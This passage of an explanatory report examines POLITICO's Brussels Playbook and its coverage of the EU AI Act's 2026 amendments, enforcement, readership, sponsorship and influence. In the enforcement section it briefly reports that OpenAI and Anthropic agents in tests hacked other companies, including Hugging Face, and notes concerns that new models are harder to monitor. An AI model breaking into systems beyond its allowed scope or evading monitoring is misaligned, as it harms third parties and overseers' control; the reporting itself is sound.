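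Negotiators gave up about five hours before Playbook's usual 7am dispatch, which left time for at least a short item. The timing suited the newsletter much better than that of the December 2023 trilogue. None of the outlets that relayed POLITICO's reporting on the collapse cited Playbook.

### What the deal changed

Negotiators reached agreement on Thursday 7 May, after nine hours in the third trilogue, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The main changes were these:

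| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit checks | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Under the Act's high-risk rules | Excluded |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Due in August 2026 | Due by 2 December 2026 |
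| "Nudifier" apps | No specific ban | Banned |

Germany and the centre-right got only part of what they wanted. Machinery was excluded, Reuters reported, but medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment stayed under the Act, with an extra year to comply. Their makers gained from a narrower definition of "safety component". According to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, an AI component is exempt from the high-risk duties if it only assists the user or improves performance, and creates no risk to health or safety. A lift company could probably use AI to shorten waiting times without meeting those duties, but not to control the brakes.

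The ban on nudifiers made the law stricter. It followed a scandal over sexualised images of real people produced by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Companies also got much less extra time to mark AI-generated content than the leaked draft had offered.

The Parliament adopted the package in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved it on 29 June. The approval came about five weeks before the original high-risk rules would have taken effect.

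### Delay, rollback or simplification

The Commission called its plan a simplification. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), the official page for the wider package, promises "immediate relief" and a first step to "optimise" the application of the rules. On the day of the proposal, officials insisted that the changes to the AI Act were minor and not a step backwards. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* judged that these efforts "were not particularly successful".

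POLITICO used harsher words than the Commission. In its April headlines, it described a push to "weaken" the rules and a deal to "delay" the law. It described the privacy half of the package as "slashing", while the Commission spoke of trimming "excess fat". The Future of Life Institute's summary of Haeck's report on the collapse also uses "rollback", although that may be the institute's word rather than Haeck's. In an article that the institute summarised in March, Amnesty International called the plans an unprecedented rollback of digital protections and said that "simplification" was a cover for deregulation.

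Other news outlets wrote about the dispute in much the same way as POLITICO, so the framing was not POLITICO's alone. For Euronews, Armangau (2025) put the delay in the headline, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, and reported that experts and MEPs regretted the "rowback". GigaLaw's *Europeans Fail to Reach Agreement on AI Rules* uses the term "watered-down". *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, makes the same judgement in its title and cites American pressure as one cause. For MLex, Newman (2026), in *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business*, focused on who had won.

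"Delay" is the most accurate of these words for the high-risk rules, because most of the duties stay the same and only start later. "Simplification" fits the exclusion of machinery if it spares companies a second set of checks, and "rollback" fits too, since the Act covers less than it did. Some people who thought the original law too strict were also unimpressed. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) complains of overregulation, but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought itself time.

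### Enforcement since August 2026

The amendments did not postpone the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Just before the powers took effect, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

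POLITICO's technology desk had been covering the dangers of advanced models since the spring. In April Haeck reported that a parliamentary committee had invited Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that the company had decided not to release. Haeck and Kathryn Carlson also reported that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a September POLITICO report that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, had advised commissioners to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models.

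The clearest contribution under the Playbook name came from its podcast, the Brussels Playbook Week Ender. After the hacking incidents, Axel Voss, the German MEP who had opposed his own government's plan in 2023, said on the podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. His criticism was awkward for Commission President Ursula von der Leyen because he belonged to her party. Haeck and Anne McElvoy turned the interview into an article for POLITICO Pro, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised in October. News usually reaches Pro's paying subscribers before Playbook's free readers, but this story started on the free podcast.

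The same issue of Uuk's newsletter covers a POLITICO report by Mathieu Pollet and Haeck on Virkkunen's pledge, made at a conference, to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite resistance from the United States. President Trump had called existential risks from AI a "hoax". Virkkunen argued that regulation can build the trust that innovation needs, and said that talks were under way in the G7 and elsewhere. Her pledge commits the EU to talks, but an agreement would still need US support. After Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing the effort, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

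Other outlets led the reporting on the first enforcement case. Bertuzzi, who had moved again, wrote Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) credited Euronews with reporting that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

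In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Henning, by then at the news site Rapporteur, reported that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a concern that Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) also reported in Belgium. Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could open as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

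## Who reads it, who pays for it and what influence can be shown

Brussels Playbook has more than 150,000 subscribers, and surveys regularly rank POLITICO at or near the top of the outlets that matter in Brussels. Companies, including some with a stake in EU laws, pay to reach those readers. It is much harder to show that the newsletter changed what anyone did about the AI Act.

### The subscriber list

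The subscriber figures come from POLITICO itself. Digiday's *Politico's London Playbook email newsletter has 30,000 subscribers one year in* gives the figures for 2015 and 2018, and POLITICO's Matthew Kaminski gave the 2016 figure in a talk. The next figure is from POLITICO's press page (Politico Europe, 2022), and the latest is from *Why audio and video is 'big part' of Politico growth strategy* (Brooker, 2026), published by the trade site Press Gazette.

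| Date | Subscribers |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | 38,000, inherited at the launch |
| March 2016 | 43,000 |
| Autumn 2018 | More than 80,000 |
| June 2022 | More than 115,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 150,000 |

Playbook added only about 5,000 subscribers in its first year and grew mostly after that, so it inherited nearly all of its early audience.

Kaminski told Digiday that the Brussels and London Playbooks had the highest open rates of POLITICO's European newsletters, above the industry average of about 22%, but he would not disclose the figures. The new podcast has about 15,000 listeners an episode, a tenth of the number of newsletter subscribers.

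Little is known about the readers' jobs. On the German Marshall Fund page, POLITICO describes many of its readers as "thought leaders and decisionmakers", but it does not break down its subscriber figures by profession. The European Parliament has 720 members and fewer than 1,000 journalists hold EU accreditation, so those two groups could make up at most about 1% of the list. The rest presumably includes officials, diplomats, lobbyists, company staff and many people who simply follow politics.

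In *EurActiv's The Brief, POLITICO's Playbook and the impending Brussels bubble e-mail newsletter*, written for the communications firm FleishmanHillard, Kobie said that "we were hooked" soon after the launch. A POLITICO executive told Brooker that a "rather high-ranking EU minister" listens to the podcast while brushing her teeth.

Kaminski argued in 2018 that the size of the subscriber list hardly matters. If a few dozen powerful people read Playbook, he said, hundreds of others will want to know what those people are reading. He was talking about the London edition, but the argument applies at least as well to Brussels. It also means growth from 38,000 to 150,000 subscribers is not evidence of growing influence.

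### What the influence polls measure

The usual evidence for POLITICO's standing is the EU Media Poll, which began in 2016. The polling firm ComRes, now Savanta, runs it for the public relations company Burson, formerly Burson-Marsteller and then BCW. The pollsters ask people who work in or around the EU institutions how influential various sources are in giving them the information they need to make decisions.

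For the 2018 edition, Savanta ComRes (2018) interviewed 230 people online: 76 members of the European Parliament, 43 staff of EU institutions and 111 "opinion formers", a group that included journalists, according to Press Gazette. POLITICO came first, with 69% calling it very or fairly influential, against 62% for the Financial Times. BCW (2020) reported that the Financial Times led with 81%, although POLITICO still had the most "very influential" ratings. POLITICO led again with 80% in BCW's *EU Media Poll 2022* (2022), where its strongest admirers most often cited its insider access.

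In Burson's *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023), POLITICO and The Economist tied at 74%, and the Financial Times had 73%. The interviews took place between April and July, a few months before the fight over foundation models. The sample had shrunk to 170 people, only 20 of them MEPs, so a single MEP could move that group's result by five points. Even a random sample of 170 would leave each overall figure uncertain by about seven points either way, so the order of the top three means very little.

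POLITICO also did best among opinion formers, the group furthest from the drafting of legislation. They made up more than half of the 2023 sample, and 80% of them rated POLITICO influential. Staff of the EU institutions ranked The Economist first, with 72%.

In the 2023 poll, the share of respondents who got their information from email newsletters fell from 79% to 56% in a year, which looks odd because Playbook's own list was growing. Some of the drop probably came from the change of sample. Euractiv, a competitor that placed fifth in the 2025 edition of the poll, reported that the researcher behind it had admitted serious flaws. Euractiv also questioned the small sample, which is a fair complaint.

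Even a large, well-drawn sample would record only people's own impressions. Burson's *EU Media Poll 2025 Launch* (2025) advertised a survey of which outlets "truly shape decisions in the EU", but an official who calls POLITICO influential may mean only that everyone in the office reads it. The rating also covers POLITICO as a whole, not Playbook alone. Personal contacts and professional colleagues each scored 93% in 2018, far above any news outlet.

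Even small differences in the poll can be used for publicity. After the first edition, a little-known site announced in EU Reporter's *#EuMediaPoll* (2016) that it was more influential than the Guardian's website, because it had scored 8% and the Guardian's site 6%.

### Sponsors and Pro subscribers

A Playbook sponsor can buy the "presented by" line in the headline and a message in the text. Digiday reported in 2018 that ExxonMobil and BP had each run advertisements in the London edition for a week at a time. *Politico Europe reports ‘significant growth’ as its team reaches 350 people* (Maher, 2025) lists Rolls-Royce, Goldman Sachs, Lloyds Banking Group and the software company Intuit among one month's Playbook sponsors. Rolls-Royce promoted investment in its combat aircraft systems as a way for the British government to raise growth, so its message presumably ran in the London edition too.

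Advertisers such as fighter jet makers want to reach the people who decide what governments buy and regulate, and POLITICO sells its newsletters on that basis. On a 2022 sales page, it promised to put brands "at the forefront of power". It also cited the 2020 EU Media Poll, a public relations firm's survey, as proof that it was the most influential media company among EU staff.

Subscriptions to POLITICO Pro bring in more money. They made up 28% of POLITICO Europe's revenue in early 2016 and about half by 2018. Kate Day, the senior executive editor in Europe, told Maher that they accounted for 50% to 60% by April 2025. In June 2022 Pro had more than 1,050 client organisations in 33 countries. Playbook helps POLITICO find new clients, since its free readers include people whose employers might pay for more detail.

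The objection to this business model is that one company can be an advertiser, a Pro client, the sponsor of an event, a source for reporters and the subject of their stories. In 2018 London Playbook held a breakfast with Matt Hancock, the former culture secretary, in partnership with BSA, a trade group for software companies. Teffer's *Belgium prepares probe into Politico tobacco sponsorship*, published by EUobserver, reported that Belgian authorities were examining whether a deal between POLITICO and British American Tobacco broke the law on tobacco advertising. The inquiry did not itself establish wrongdoing, but the case illustrates how valuable POLITICO's audience is to an industry that has few other ways to advertise.

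POLITICO's owner, Axel Springer, also has a commercial link to OpenAI, a company at the centre of the AI Act. The two companies announced a deal on the use of Axel Springer's journalism on 13 December 2023, five days after negotiators agreed on the Act. POLITICO's technology desk was therefore covering OpenAI's legal obligations while Axel Springer was presumably negotiating with OpenAI.

POLITICO keeps some of this work separate from its newsroom, in a unit called POLITICO Studio that makes campaigns for clients. Readers can see who has paid from the "presented by" label. Neither the separate unit nor the label establishes what a sponsor may see or ask for before an edition goes out. Day defended POLITICO by saying it has too many clients to depend on any one of them. When the US government said in 2025 that it would cancel its contracts, worth $8.2 million the year before, POLITICO stood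 to lose about 3% of its global revenue. Day's defence is a good answer to concerns about pressure from a single client, but a weaker one to concerns about upsetting a whole industry, such as technology, that buys both advertising and subscriptions.

The sponsorship examples above do not come from the weeks of either fight over the AI Act. Anyone with a full archive of the emails could check whether a technology company sponsored the newsletter in November 2023 or April 2026. POLITICO's coverage gives some indirect evidence that sponsors did not shape it, since a sponsor hoping for lighter regulation would not have chosen phrases such as "power grab" in 2023 and "weaken AI rules" in 2026.

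Like POLITICO, EUobserver sells access to lawmakers' attention. Its *Partner with us* (2026) offers advertisers the chance to "shape a specific legislative debate" by reaching MEPs, Commission officials and advisers "at the right moment".

### Setting the agenda

There is better evidence that POLITICO affects what other journalists cover. In February 2026, staff at the Council of the EU, working with the media scholar Sophie Lecheler, surveyed all 917 journalists accredited in Brussels. In an open question, they asked which news organisations did most to set the agenda there. According to the Council's *Live from Brussels II*, 88% of respondents put POLITICO in their top three, 74% named the Financial Times, and 26% each named Euractiv and Reuters. Journalists also said they used these outlets most when researching stories on EU affairs.

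Only 143 people replied, and reporters from online-only outlets were over-represented. Some respondents may have worked for POLITICO, which had about 175 journalists in Europe in 2025. But POLITICO's lead over Euractiv is much too wide for these problems to account for it.

A morning digest is especially useful to this press corps. More than two-thirds of accredited journalists are political generalists, and a reporter who has to cover a summit, a budget and a farmers' protest in one week cannot follow every draft of the AI Act. Jack Blanchard, who first wrote London Playbook, said in CJR's *Inside Politico's new London newsletter* (2017) that the first reader he pictured was himself in his old job as a newspaper's political editor. If editors read Playbook before their morning meetings, a short item can lead another newspaper to assign a reporter to the story. POLITICO claimed in 2022 that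 traditional media picked up its stories 400 times a month.

Trade groups also pass on POLITICO's stories. In April 2026 techUK, which represents British technology companies, told its members about a POLITICO report that European cloud services had proved about 10% cheaper in EU tenders.

EU institutions also influence the press. Journalists in the Council's survey counted off-the-record briefings by EU institutions among their most important sources. The share who rated spokespeople for the Council's rotating presidency as important rose from 34% in 2021 to 67% in 2026. The presidency negotiates in the trilogues, so a story that seems to set the agenda may have started as one of its briefings. The ten subjects that the journalists covered most, led by defence and the economy, do not include technology.

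### Rivals

Playbook's readers can choose other newsletters, such as Rapporteur AM, whose author, Eddy Wax, used to co-write Playbook. Its format is similar, with a greeting, a lead story, shorter items and gossip. The edition of 3 December 2026, *Von der Leyen builds spy watchtower*, opened with original reporting on a new intelligence unit inside the Commission and quoted a person briefed on the plans. Euractiv has competed with Playbook since 2016, when it launched The Brief, an afternoon email that Kobie said had plenty of "sass and snark".

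Specialist services are more serious competitors on a law like the AI Act. MLex sells regulatory news, mostly to lawyers and companies, and the French service Contexte sells detailed coverage of lawmaking. Only 15% of respondents in the 2023 EU Media Poll called MLex influential, but two years later MLex had the leaked draft of the AI amendments first. A service with a small audience can still compete if that audience includes the few hundred people working on a particular law. Those people can also read the Future of Life Institute's free newsletter on the Act, which Uuk used in November 2026 to report who would chair the Act's new advisory forum.

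Competition makes it harder to credit any one outlet with an effect. In November 2023 and again in November 2025, several newsrooms obtained the same document within days, so officials would have learned of it without POLITICO.

### Innovation against regulation

A newsletter might also influence a law by shaping what people think the argument is about. Critics of the AI debate object most to the idea that Europe must choose between innovation and regulation, which Amnesty International calls a false choice. For example, a hiring system that has to pass a discrimination test is still a new product, and employers may be more willing to buy it.

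*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates corporate power, argues that large American technology companies deliberately promoted this choice. SOMO cites a leaked Google memo about an earlier digital law. The memo set out a plan to "reset the political narrative" with the help of academics and think tanks. On the AI Act, SOMO points to a claim by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, that the law would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. The think tank's parent organisation replied to SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money.

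SOMO's account gives too little weight to the governments' own motives. France and Germany had start-ups and manufacturers to protect. In his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, Mario Draghi also complained that EU rules held back technology companies. Ministers who repeat an industry-funded estimate can still be sincerely worried about falling behind.

POLITICO's best-known stories on the Act mostly framed it as a fight between governments and institutions. The Council's previous survey, in 2021, found that Brussels correspondents in general often built stories around conflict and responsibility, and less often around morality. Readers of such stories learn who is winning but little about the people affected, such as a job applicant whom an untested system might reject. The evidence here is only a handful of POLITICO headlines. A proper study of Playbook's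 own framing would compare its items on the Act with other outlets' stories and official documents from the same weeks.

### Changing the law

Neither fight over the AI Act has produced a case that shows Playbook changed the law. Showing that would require a clause that changed after an item appeared, a negotiator willing to say the item was the reason, and grounds for thinking the clause would otherwise have stayed the same.

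Researchers have the same difficulty showing the influence of lobbying. Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024), in *Platform lobbying*, studied how technology companies tried to shape the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They say the effect of such campaigns is far from settled, partly because watchdog groups write about the companies' successes and not their failures. Journalists who mainly remember their best scoops have the same bias.

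The companies do not need a newsletter to be heard. SOMO calculates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, cites a Financial Times tally of meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 election: 302 for Google, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any European company had. Digital Journal's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that the technology, energy and chemicals industries are spending more than ever on lobbying. Yet technology lobbyists were unhappy with the December 2023 deal, as Fortune (2023) found, and so were rights groups. If hundreds of private meetings do not reliably get a company the law it wants, a paragraph in a morning email is unlikely to.

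Press coverage can also make lobbying harder. Gorwa and colleagues note that quiet deals between industry and government are hard to sustain once an issue becomes public and political, because company involvement alone can then discredit a proposal. By that reasoning, POLITICO's 2023 stories on the three governments' paper may have hurt the start-ups that stood to gain from it, though the publicity also prompted the paper's supporters to speak up.
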